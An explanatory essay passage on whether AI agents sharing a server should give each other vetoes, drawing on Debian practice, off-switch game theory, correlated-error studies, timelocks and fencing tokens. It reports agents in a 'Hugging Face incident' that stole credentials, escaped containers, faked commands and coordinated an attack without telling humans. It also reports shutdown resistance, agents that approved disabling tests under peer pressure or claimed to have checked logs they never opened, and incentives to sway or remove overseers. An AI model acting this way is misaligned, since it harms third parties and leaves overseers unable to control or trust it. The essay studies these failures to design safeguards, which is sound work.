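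The recommended delay depends on how urgent the fix is and how active the maintainer has been. It is 15 days for ordinary changes and 5 days for fixes to important or release-critical bugs. Release-critical bugs are serious enough to keep a package out of a release. If all the bugs are release-critical and more than 7 days old, the delay is 2 days. The developer need not wait at all if the maintainer has also done nothing about such a bug for 7 days and no fix seems to be on the way. On November 25, 2026, the queue of Debian (2026) held seven uploads, with between 23 hours and almost four days left.

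The maintainer can ask the developer to cancel the upload or extend the delay, but cannot cancel it directly. Debian therefore expects developers to remain available until the delay ends. The maintainer can also upload a newer version of the package, which makes the system reject the delayed one. This is effectively a veto that the developer cannot ignore, but it takes the maintainer some work.

In the discussion of Debian's *Bug#1109323* (2025), one developer explains why a fix should go through if nobody objects. A volunteer with little time can write, report and upload the fix on the same day, and users will still get it if both the volunteer and the maintainer are then too busy to do anything more. For a security hole that attackers are already exploiting, the same developer would upload the fix immediately, with great care, and report it afterwards.

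Debian's manual requires a longer wait before a developer takes over a neglected package. The developer announces the plan in a bug report and waits 21 days, during which one objection from a maintainer or a member of the packaging team stops the takeover. If nobody answers, the developer may upload a new version with a further delay of at least seven days. The maintainer can still object during this second wait, but has to explain why. The absent owner has at least 28 days to respond, far longer than anyone could have had in the Hugging Face incident, when an agent replaced a missing file after a countdown.

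### Going ahead or stopping

Apache and Debian treat silence as consent mainly for changes to software, and both keep earlier versions. A bad change can still cause trouble before somebody reverses it, but the package is not lost. Their experience therefore supports going ahead on silence when an action is reversible, but it is little evidence about irreversible actions, such as deleting a cache that nobody can rebuild.

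Whether to go ahead after silence depends on the remaining chance of harm and on what the acting agent would lose by stopping. Suppose again that forty hours could be lost, but that any of the ten peers could recognise the danger. If all of them have read the announcement, going ahead is better when A would lose more than 12 seconds by stopping. That threshold rises to 20 minutes if there is a 10% chance that nobody was reading, and to about two hours if A knows that nobody has read the announcement.

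Stopping on silence gives every absent peer a veto that it never chose to use. It also creates a new volunteer's dilemma, because some peer must make the effort to approve A's plan, and peers that gain nothing from A's job have little reason to do so. At Apache, a proposal that gets too few votes may stay open until someone clears it away. Busy agents could leave many harmless actions waiting in the same way, and agents would then be tempted to stop announcing them.

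If agents registered which shared objects they use, A would need answers only from B and C, which would remove much of this burden. If C did not reply, A would have to weigh its failing job against a possible loss of forty hours, and in most cases it should leave the cache alone. If A could easily undo the change, it could treat C's silence as consent after the usual wait.

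## When the peers share the same mistake or the same aim

Agents on one server often run on the same model with similar instructions, so if one overlooks a fault, the others may too. Or they may all recognise that an action is harmful and want it anyway. In both cases, extra peers add much less protection than the earlier formulas suggest, because those formulas treat the peers' objections as independent.

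### Why ten copies are not ten checks

Let b be the probability that a harmful action falls into a blind spot that all the peers share. Outside the blind spot, each of the n peers again objects with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of a missed objection is then

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n.

More peers shrink only the second term. With d at 0.5, the chance of a missed objection is:

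| Peers | No shared blind spot | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

If b is 0.2, going from five peers to a hundred prevents only 2.5 more missed objections per 100 harmful actions. A longer wait doesn't help much either.

A d of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic. In *TeamBench* (2026), AI verifiers that checked other agents' work had a false-accept rate of 49%, or 39% on an audited subset of the tasks. Some approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that the work was finished. Copies of one model could easily share these failures.

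Silence also becomes weaker evidence. In the earlier example, silence from ten peers that had all read the announcement lowered the chance of harm from 5% to less than 0.01%. With b at 0.2, the chance falls only to 1.7%. If forty hours of work are at stake, agent A should go ahead only if it would lose more than about 42 minutes by stopping, compared with 12 seconds in the earlier example.

Peers can also share false alarms, in which case raising the veto threshold doesn't reduce them. If ten copies all object to the same 5% of harmless actions, a rule that requires three vetoes blocks the same actions as a rule that requires one.

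### How often models fail together

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for the rate at which all models in a group get the same question wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models, so finding b requires counting the joint failures directly.

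When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right, but without the answer options, all the models failed the same 10 (13%). A peer reading an announcement is closer to the second situation, since nobody gives it a list of possible faults to choose from.

For copies of one model, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers. Between different models of similar accuracy it was 0.42. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert such a correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

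n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this formula, ten copies with Chen's correlation are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and ten different models to 2.1. Kohli's own panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The number of independent votes matters most for majority decisions. A veto needs only one dissenter, so the more relevant figure for vetoes is the 5% of questions that all nine models got wrong.

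These are all test questions with known answers, and nobody seems to have measured b for agents that judge each other's announcements. But Anthropic has shown how alike agents can be when they act. Thirty agents running on one model started together on building a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the thirty would both have chosen that name 35% of the time. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could talk to each other.

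The similar failures are better evidence of a shared blind spot than the shared branch name is. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### When one peer holds the deciding fact

Copies of a model can still know different things, as C does about its library. Anthropic tested whether groups use such differences. Four agents discussed a decision, such as a hire or a property purchase, and then voted for one of two options. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, but individual members held facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the other.

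Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often a majority of the group chose the right option. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups failed because members didn't mention what only they knew, or didn't insist on it once the others agreed.

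A veto would address only one of these failures. If C's objection alone stops the deletion, C does not need to convince anyone that its library matters. But C still has to recognise that the deletion affects it and object, and a veto does not help with that.

Newer models may be better at drawing such facts out. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in teams where a scripted teammate held the deciding fact without seeing its importance. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic obtained the fact and solved the task in 88% of tests, compared with 30% for models with downloadable weights. The setting was easier than Anthropic's because the group had not already settled on a wrong answer. Still, the result suggests that A should ask "does anyone need a file from this cache after today?" instead of only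 inviting objections.

### Whether a peer's example counts as permission

Peers can also come to share a mistake because one of them makes it first. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested whether agents treat a peer's rule-breaking as permission to do the same. Each of seven programming tasks contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The only way to pass was to change the test, which the instructions forbade. Zhang gave the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash under four conditions:

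- The agent learned only that the test was contradictory.
- It also read that "Agent-22" had changed the test and that no penalty was recorded.
- It read the same about Agent-22, but with the change blocked and reverted as a violation.
- It read a forged message in which a human supposedly authorised the change.

Agent-22's example had almost no effect. In 104 valid runs that mentioned Agent-22, no agent changed the test, whether or not Agent-22 had got away with it. The forged authorisation worked in 3 of 52 runs, twice with Sol and once with Gemini, which restored the test on its next turn. A message that claims a human's authority therefore seems more dangerous than a peer's example.

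The 104 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because the instructions in most of them explicitly told the agent never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation. Only 30 runs lacked that instruction, and a true violation rate of almost 10% could still produce no violations in 30 runs. Agent-22 was also only one peer, described in a written report, while an agent on the Hugging Face board could watch hundreds of others at work.

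The number of peers backing a request does seem to matter. Wu and colleagues had a teammate ask the tested model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48% when four, eight or sixteen backed the request. It approved in only 8% with fifteen neutral teammates present, so the increase came from the support rather than the size of the team. Fable 5.1's approval rate rose from 0 to 11% with sixteen supporters, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved. Some agents may therefore be least likely to veto the plans that have the most support from their peers.

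*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of human forecasters, also supports this. It found that members of one team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. People who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often. The teams may not have been formed at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not explain the difference. Still, it would take little effort to hide the other peers' reactions from each peer until it has given its own.

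### When the peers want the same thing

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and took part anyway. One noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." About 20% of the agents on the board were involved when one confirmed, early on July 11, that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then quickly rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board.

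A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did so. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no user it could notify. Some treated the message board as if it were the proper authority, including one that found a private key in some logs and called on the board for urgent containment.

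A peer objects only if it notices the harm and cares about it. These agents noticed the harm, but few cared enough to object. They did protest when somebody overwrote their files or impersonated them. A veto among peers therefore protects what the peers value, which includes outsiders only as far as the peers care about them.

If a binding rule had let any agent veto the attack, a single objector might have stopped it. Up to fifty or so of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and one of them concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should keep away. But the published account does not mention that this agent objected, and nobody had put the attack as a whole to the board. Opposing several hundred peers is also harder than staying out. A guarantee like k-oversight would not have helped either, unless it could withstand about 480 agents with the same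 aim.

The agents on the board were not a typical sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of what an average agent would do. But the same selection is likely wherever agents gather around a purpose, and it means that the peers that read an announcement are the ones most inclined to approve of it.

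### How good order can serve a bad end

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents on the board together reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less clear how much their holds and other rules contributed, because the investigators could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By July 13 the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

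The agents' norms also overcame individual reluctance. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its promise. KAM1196A noted that its "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget, but appears to have decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

Peer approval can also make a harmful action look legitimate. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. When the investigators asked an analysis agent to review an earlier write-up of this episode, it replied that the behaviour might be less concerning than it seemed, partly because the board had approved it. The board had no authority over Hugging Face's code, so its approval should not have affected the assessment.

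The agents still held back from some actions. A peer vetoed the plan to email a researcher, and the sender obeyed. Another agent had a key that it could have used to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risks, but kept using its stolen credentials. Zhang also cites a study of large groups of research agents in which cheating spread through shared infrastructure while other agents began whistleblowing and enforcing norms. A peer veto may block the steps that even a misbehaving group finds unacceptable, such as deceiving a person or destroying servers, while the rest of the plan goes ahead.

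### Peers from different model families

Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. Chen's correlations of 0.80 and 0.42 support this recommendation in the case of shared mistakes. Zhang's experiments with agents that share a message board provide some direct evidence. Teams of three that combined Sol, Fable and Gemini recognised the contradiction in the task in 19 of 21 runs, against 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. A gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The mixed teams seem to have gained from dividing the work, with Sol often finding the problem, Fable warning the others not to touch the test and alerting a human, and Gemini checking the claims.

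Models from different companies are still far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors. On one benchmark, two models from different companies with no known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

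Adding weaker models for variety can make a group perform worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined two small models did worse than the better of the two alone in six of eight comparisons, and mixing barely changed how often members adopted each other's answers. But those teams had to agree on an answer. A veto lets a weak peer add an objection without outvoting a strong one, although it also leads to more false vetoes.

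It would be better to choose peers that make different errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the strongest models are often the most similar, and that accounting for differences in their errors improved a team's results. For vetoes, an operator could slip announcements with known faults onto the board and count how many no peer vetoes. If a mixed group reduced b from 0.2 to 0.05, ten peers would miss 5% of harmful actions instead of 20%.

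None of this evidence concerns shared aims. Both models in the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, but Anderson describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated through public code repositories. Adding a model from a second company therefore doesn't guarantee that a peer will object.

### A veto for whoever would bear the harm

Whoever would bear the harm often knows something the peers do not, as C did with its library. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives indirect evidence for this from a system in which AI critics reviewed financial analyses. In 41 sessions, every critic approved the result but the user rejected it. The critics in all of these sessions lacked information they needed, and adding more critics of the same kind would not have supplied it.

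None of these experiments directly tests a veto for outsiders, but the Hugging Face incident shows two difficulties. The agents did not intend to ask Hugging Face. They did ask the owners of some restricted datasets for access, and a few agreed. One agent chose which stolen account to send its request from, picking one that looked more established and so was more likely to win approval. An owner who doesn't know who is asking, or why, may consent to what a veto should prevent.

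### A route to a human

The evidence that agents will report a problem is strongest when the person to tell is obvious. In one group of tests by Wu and colleagues, a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. All five leading models reported this to the person accountable for the result in every test they took, while the weakest model in the study did so in 38% of its tests. The Hugging Face incident differed in more than the lack of an obvious person to tell, because most of the agents took part in the scheme they would have been reporting.

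Agents that can escalate to a human don't always do so. Every agent in Zhang's experiments had that option. Under the stricter instructions, Fable escalated in all 53 of its runs and Sol in 10 of 53. Under different instructions, which told agents to stop if a test was flawed, Fable escalated in 6 of 28 runs and Sol in none of 14. An operator who wants to hear about disputes should therefore tell agents to report them as well as to stop.

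A human may also receive a reassuring report that is false. Wu and colleagues asked models to review teammates' test logs. One log was missing entries that would have revealed a forbidden change, and leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened that log. But with sixteen teammates, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs and still made a claim about all of them in 74% of runs. This never happened with four teammates or fewer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. A person who relies on such reports should ask which logs the agent opened, and can check the answer against its command record.

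## Why an agent would heed a veto, and how to make it binding

On a message board, a veto works only if the agent that announced the action chooses to obey it. During the Hugging Face incident, the agent that planned to email a researcher obeyed, although nothing on the board could have stopped it. Game theory gives conditions under which an agent that aims for good results would wait for a veto and respect it. Those conditions often fail between peers, so an operator may need software that blocks vetoed actions.

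### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice between acting and waiting. A robot considers an action that is worth U to a human. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but is unsure of its value, while the human knows it. The robot has three options:

- It acts at once, which yields U.
- It announces the action and waits. The human either lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
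- It switches itself off, which yields 0.

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then yields E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. A robot that doesn't wait has to decide on the average alone, so it can get no more than max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A perfect judge lets only the good actions through, so waiting yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, a gain of 6.

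If the judge is perfect, the gain is never negative, because free information cannot make a rational decision worse. The gain falls to zero if the robot is certain the action is good. The robot needs no separate rule about obedience, because it treats the veto as evidence that the action is worse than it thought.

The argument fails if the veto is unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A peer that objects to everything, or objects at random, likewise gives an agent no reason to wait.

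### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose now that the judge blocks 30% of good actions and misses half of the bad ones. Waiting yields

0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.6,

which is only slightly more than the 2 from acting at once. If the delay costs 1, waiting yields 1.6 and the agent does better by acting immediately.

The general condition extends the earlier inequality for grace periods, which left out false vetoes. As before, p is the chance of harm, L the loss, w the cost of the wait, and d and f the chances that the judge stops a harmful or a harmless action. Let G be the gain from a harmless action. For an action worth taking on average, waiting beats acting at once if

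p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × G + w.

In the example, the judge prevents an average loss of 3, but false vetoes and the delay together cause a loss of 3.4. The agent would have reason to wait if the judge blocked fewer than 25% of good actions.

An agent may be right to ignore an off switch if it trusts its own judgement more than that of whoever controls the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to have a good reason for pressing the off switch.

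Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for a common version of the model. The agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The judge makes random errors, mostly when little is at stake, and β measures how random the judge's choices are. The agent is willing to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if it expects more than that, and drops the plan if it expects less. Doubling the agent's uncertainty makes the range four times as wide. The formula uses the agent's own uncertainty, so an overconfident agent will skip the wait in the cases where it most needs a second opinion.

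*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normal distributions and this pattern of errors are usually unrealistic. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind corrigibility in this family of models: the game happens only once, the human is rational, and asking the human carries no penalty. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that avoids being switched off. All three are false for agents on a shared server, which repeatedly announce actions to peers that make mistakes, and lose time whenever they wait.

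### Whose loss the agent counts

In the off-switch game, U measures what the action is worth to the judge. A peer's veto usually protects the peer's own job, which the acting agent may not care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative agent defers to another actor if it is unsure what that actor wants and expects the actor to choose well. This conclusion assumes cooperation, since the robot in the game has no aim except the human's benefit.

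Suppose the action in the example always brings agent A's user 10, and in the harmful case agent B loses 40, for a total of −30 as before. If A weights B's loss k times as heavily as its own user's gain, the harmful case is worth 10 − 40k to A. A has a reason to obey B's veto only if k is above 1/4. With equal weight (k = 1), A gains 6 on average by waiting for a perfect veto. With half weight it gains 2, and with a quarter or less it gains nothing.

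A company that runs all the agents on a server can tell them to count each other's losses in full. Agents from different companies have no common operator to give that instruction. Their training may also make them less likely to heed a veto. Anderson warns that pressure to withstand exploitation by other agents may tie an agent more closely to its current goal and make it less corrigible. An agent that has learned to resist manipulative peers might dismiss an honest veto along with the dishonest ones.

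### What each side knows

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, and their main example happens to concern deleting files. A human wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code for the job from another agent. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

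| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. The human's best policy is then to stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the switch, even though both sides want the same outcome and the human makes no mistakes.

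The assistant could also tell the human which code it has. The human would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can make the whole decision without loss.

Giving the human more information, or letting the human and the assistant exchange only short messages, never lowers the average result under the best joint strategy, but it can make the assistant wait less often. These results describe optimal play in a single round where feedback carries no penalty, so they do not predict how often real agents would skip a wait. They do support having A announce everything it knows about the cache, including its size, its recent users and whether a backup exists. If A leaves out a decisive fact, B's veto carries less information and A has less reason to heed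 it.

### Agents that would each wait alone

Agents that would each wait for a human when acting alone may not wait when they act as a group. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two agents that each control one advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Both know the manager sometimes chooses badly.

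The first agent expects these results:

| First agent | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent cancels its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

If the second agent cancels its campaign, the first prefers to wait. Otherwise the first prefers to act, because if it doesn't, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. When the first agent acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager. Yet both would expect to do better if they both waited, with 0.39 for the first agent and 0.40 for the second.

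Each agent's estimate in this example, 0.48, is only just below the threshold of 0.5 at which it would stop waiting even when alone. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with many other ways of combining the two values.

If the joint value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, each agent's choice depends only on its own action, and a group of any size waits if each member would wait alone. A small departure from the sum is enough to break this. If running two actions together adds an extra 0.15, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 values it at 0.55 when the other agent acts, and stops waiting. The values of actions on shared infrastructure will rarely sum exactly. For instance, if A and B each delete a cache to make room for the same job, the second deletion frees space that nobody needs.

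In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two national AI systems that detect a threat to undersea cables. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. If x is the chance that the other waits, the expected payoff is 2 + 4x for waiting and 3 + x for acting, so waiting is better if x is above one third.

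This gives agents a reason to ignore holds that they see others ignore. One agent in the Hugging Face incident obeyed a hold that many others were violating, but an agent that only compared expected results might well have violated it too. If software forced every agent to wait, none would risk being the only one waiting.

Both versions of the model assume the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues think communication could help agents settle on waiting, or could let them mislead each other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had earlier studied pairs of agents that can always ask a human for supervision, including a defender facing an attacker (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, 2025). Whether the defender asks depends on what it believes about the game and about how rational the human is.

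### A reason to work around the veto

An agent that expects to learn nothing from a veto has reason to avoid it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes this argument about agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. Let X be what such an agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the chance that somebody does, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL, whatever its goal is, and would benefit from a lower v.

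If A is certain that its deletion is worth 10 and expects a 30% chance of a veto, the veto costs it 3 on average. A would accept any cost below 3 to avoid it. Clark lists four possible responses:

- comply with the veto
- become indispensable
- influence the people who hold the veto
- remove them or their power to intervene

Which response the agent prefers depends on what each would cost and achieve.

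Giving an agent the goal of human welfare is only a partial safeguard. Clark concludes that such an agent gains nothing by harming humanity but could still gain by persuading its few overseers never to use the veto. That conclusion depends on what counts as welfare. If people are worse off whenever they lose control over the systems that govern them, persuading the overseers to give up the veto harms everyone, and the agent's own goal gives it a reason not to.

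*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports a simulation of an agent that always obeys its stop button. If the agent can lobby the people who might press the button, it does so to delay the press. With enough lobbying power, it keeps them from pressing the button for the whole run.

The incentive reverses if the agent is unsure of its goal or expects others to catch its mistakes, because the veto is then useful to it, as in the off-switch game. Clark also acknowledges that people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals, and that knowing a system's incentive isn't enough to predict what it will do. The argument is about humans who hold a veto over an agent, but it seems at least as strong when peers hold the veto, since an agent has less reason to think that a peer's objection corrects its goal.

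One proposed remedy is to rank deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five aims in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. No amount of success at the task can then make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game with incomplete information, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. The proof covers only agents with this design, and the operator of a shared server usually cannot check how a visiting agent weighs its aims.

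### Agents that refuse to stop

Agents do not always stop when somebody with clear authority tells them to. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could complete their goal, despite explicit instructions not to resist.

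This is more serious than the broken holds on the Hugging Face board, where one peer was asking another for restraint. The finding comes from an experiment, and the paper's title limits it to some leading models with unfinished tasks. But an agent waiting to delete a cache also has an unfinished task, because it announced the deletion in order to finish its job. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's run into a shutdown test, which could help an operator check agents on the work they do.

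### A queue that runs only what an agent announced

Blockchain projects often enforce a waiting period with a timelock, a program that holds an action until a set time. The permission to make the change belongs to the timelock alone, so nobody can skip the wait by acting directly. A widely used version, the TimelockController from the software company OpenZeppelin, works as follows:

1. A proposer submits the exact action and a delay, which may not be shorter than a fixed minimum.
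2. The timelock computes a hash of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. It stores the hash with the earliest time at which the action may run.
3. Until the action runs, anyone with the right to cancel can delete the entry.
4. After the delay, an executor submits the full action again. The timelock recomputes the hash and runs the action only if it matches an entry whose time has come.
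5. The timelock marks the entry as done, so that nobody can run it twice.

On the shared server, A would submit a command that deletes one particular folder. It could not announce the deletion of a harmless folder and then delete the cache, because the hash would not match. B's veto would remove the entry, so it would take effect without A's cooperation. Peers need to see the full command as well as the hash, since the hash doesn't show what the command does.

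The hash fixes the command but not the contents of the folder. If B puts new files into the cache in the twenty-ninth minute, the same command deletes those too. Terraform, the program that deleted the course platform's database, addresses this problem by letting users save a plan that lists every intended change. It won't carry out the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since. In Grigorev's case, a saved plan would have listed the course database before Terraform deleted it.

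A busy build cache changes every few minutes, so a queue that checked every file for changes would never allow the deletion. Checking the list of agents registered as users of the cache would be more practical. The queue would then reject the deletion if a new user had registered since the announcement, and A would have to announce it again.

The queue also has to run somewhere the agents cannot change. The software that turns a model's output into actions can include approval checkpoints (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). But Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to issue one command while it ran another, so a checkpoint inside the container would have offered little protection. At least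 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain faked commands or results, although all the cases the investigators saw were small tests.

A rule in an agent's instructions is even weaker if the agent can rewrite those instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

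### Separate rights to propose, cancel and execute

OpenZeppelin's timelock treats proposing, cancelling and executing as separate rights. For the build cache, an operator could assign them like this:

| Right | Holder | What a faulty or hostile holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any agent on the server | Submit harmful actions, which others can still cancel |
| Cancel | Agents registered as users of the cache | Block deletions, but not change the cache |
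| Execute | The queue's own software | Delay an action, but not run one that nobody announced |
| Change these rules | The server's human operator | Remove every other protection |

The separation lets the operator give C a veto without giving it deletion rights, and A doesn't need those rights either. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. A queue would have made no difference unless the host had also refused direct deletion commands that used that token.

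The right to change the rules needs the most protection, since an agent that holds it can shorten the delay or remove C's veto. In OpenZeppelin's timelock, a change to the minimum delay must go through the queue, so anyone who can cancel it hears of it while the old delay still applies.

Under this arrangement, the queue enforces B's veto even if B cancelled by mistake, unless the operator has provided an emergency override. The judge's error rates therefore still matter, although the agent no longer decides whether to tolerate them.

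### Leases and fencing tokens

A queue controls when an agent may act. Holds need a different kind of enforcement, because they must also stop writes that nobody has announced. One option is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. If the holder crashes, the other agents can continue once the lease expires. A hold on the Hugging Face board had no time limit unless its author set one.

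Expiry causes a problem of its own when the holder has only paused. A fencing token, a number that rises with each new lease, deals with this:

1. A receives a ten-minute lease on the cache, with the number 33.
2. A's container freezes just before A sends a deletion command, and the lease runs out.
3. B receives the next lease, with the number 34, and starts writing to the cache. B sends its number with each write.
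4. A's container resumes. A still believes that it holds the lease and sends its command with the number 33.
5. The storage software has already seen the number 34, so it rejects the command.

Checking the time before acting would not be enough, because A could freeze between the check and the command. If A's command arrives before B's first write, the storage will still carry out the deletion, because it has not yet received a number above 33. The service that grants leases can prevent this by sending each new number to the storage before it issues the lease.

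Placing a hold could likewise raise the number, and the storage would reject every write that carried an older one. This would have protected the repository that one agent overwrote despite a hold, whether that agent missed the notice or ignored it.

Leases can also protect future users if they last long enough. C could take a lease on its library that runs until after the evening test, and A's deletion would fail even if C were busy all afternoon. C would still have to know in advance that it needed the library. The storage must also check the number on every write. Ordinary file systems and command lines don't do this, so the operator would have to force every write through a program that does.

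### Who sent the veto

A queue that accepts vetoes needs a way to verify who sent them. The Hugging Face board had none. At around 07:00 UTC on July 13, one agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another because of a mix-up over handles, and that its message had triggered an action. A different agent suspected deliberate deception and noted that "names can be posted by anyone".

An agent called CDA23 responded with a scheme for signing messages. It created a pair of keys, kept the private one and posted the public one on the board under its name. CDA23 could sign a message with the private key, and any agent with the public key could check that the holder of the private key had signed exactly that text. CDA23 announced that future GO messages, which told agents to proceed, would need a signature. Wijk and colleagues believe it wanted agents to be able to prove who they were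 when they issued a HOLD, GO or VETO. CDA23 was also coordinating an attack on OpenAI's package store that day, so the scheme made the agents' rules more reliable for a harmful purpose.

Other agents took it up quickly. One checked the signatures on the first signed message and on two that followed, including a plan that asked some agents to hold. By about 08:00 it had reported the result and said it was holding. Another created its own keys and intended to use them only for high-stakes messages. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 messages with signatures up to midnight, from at least 19 agents that had published a key.

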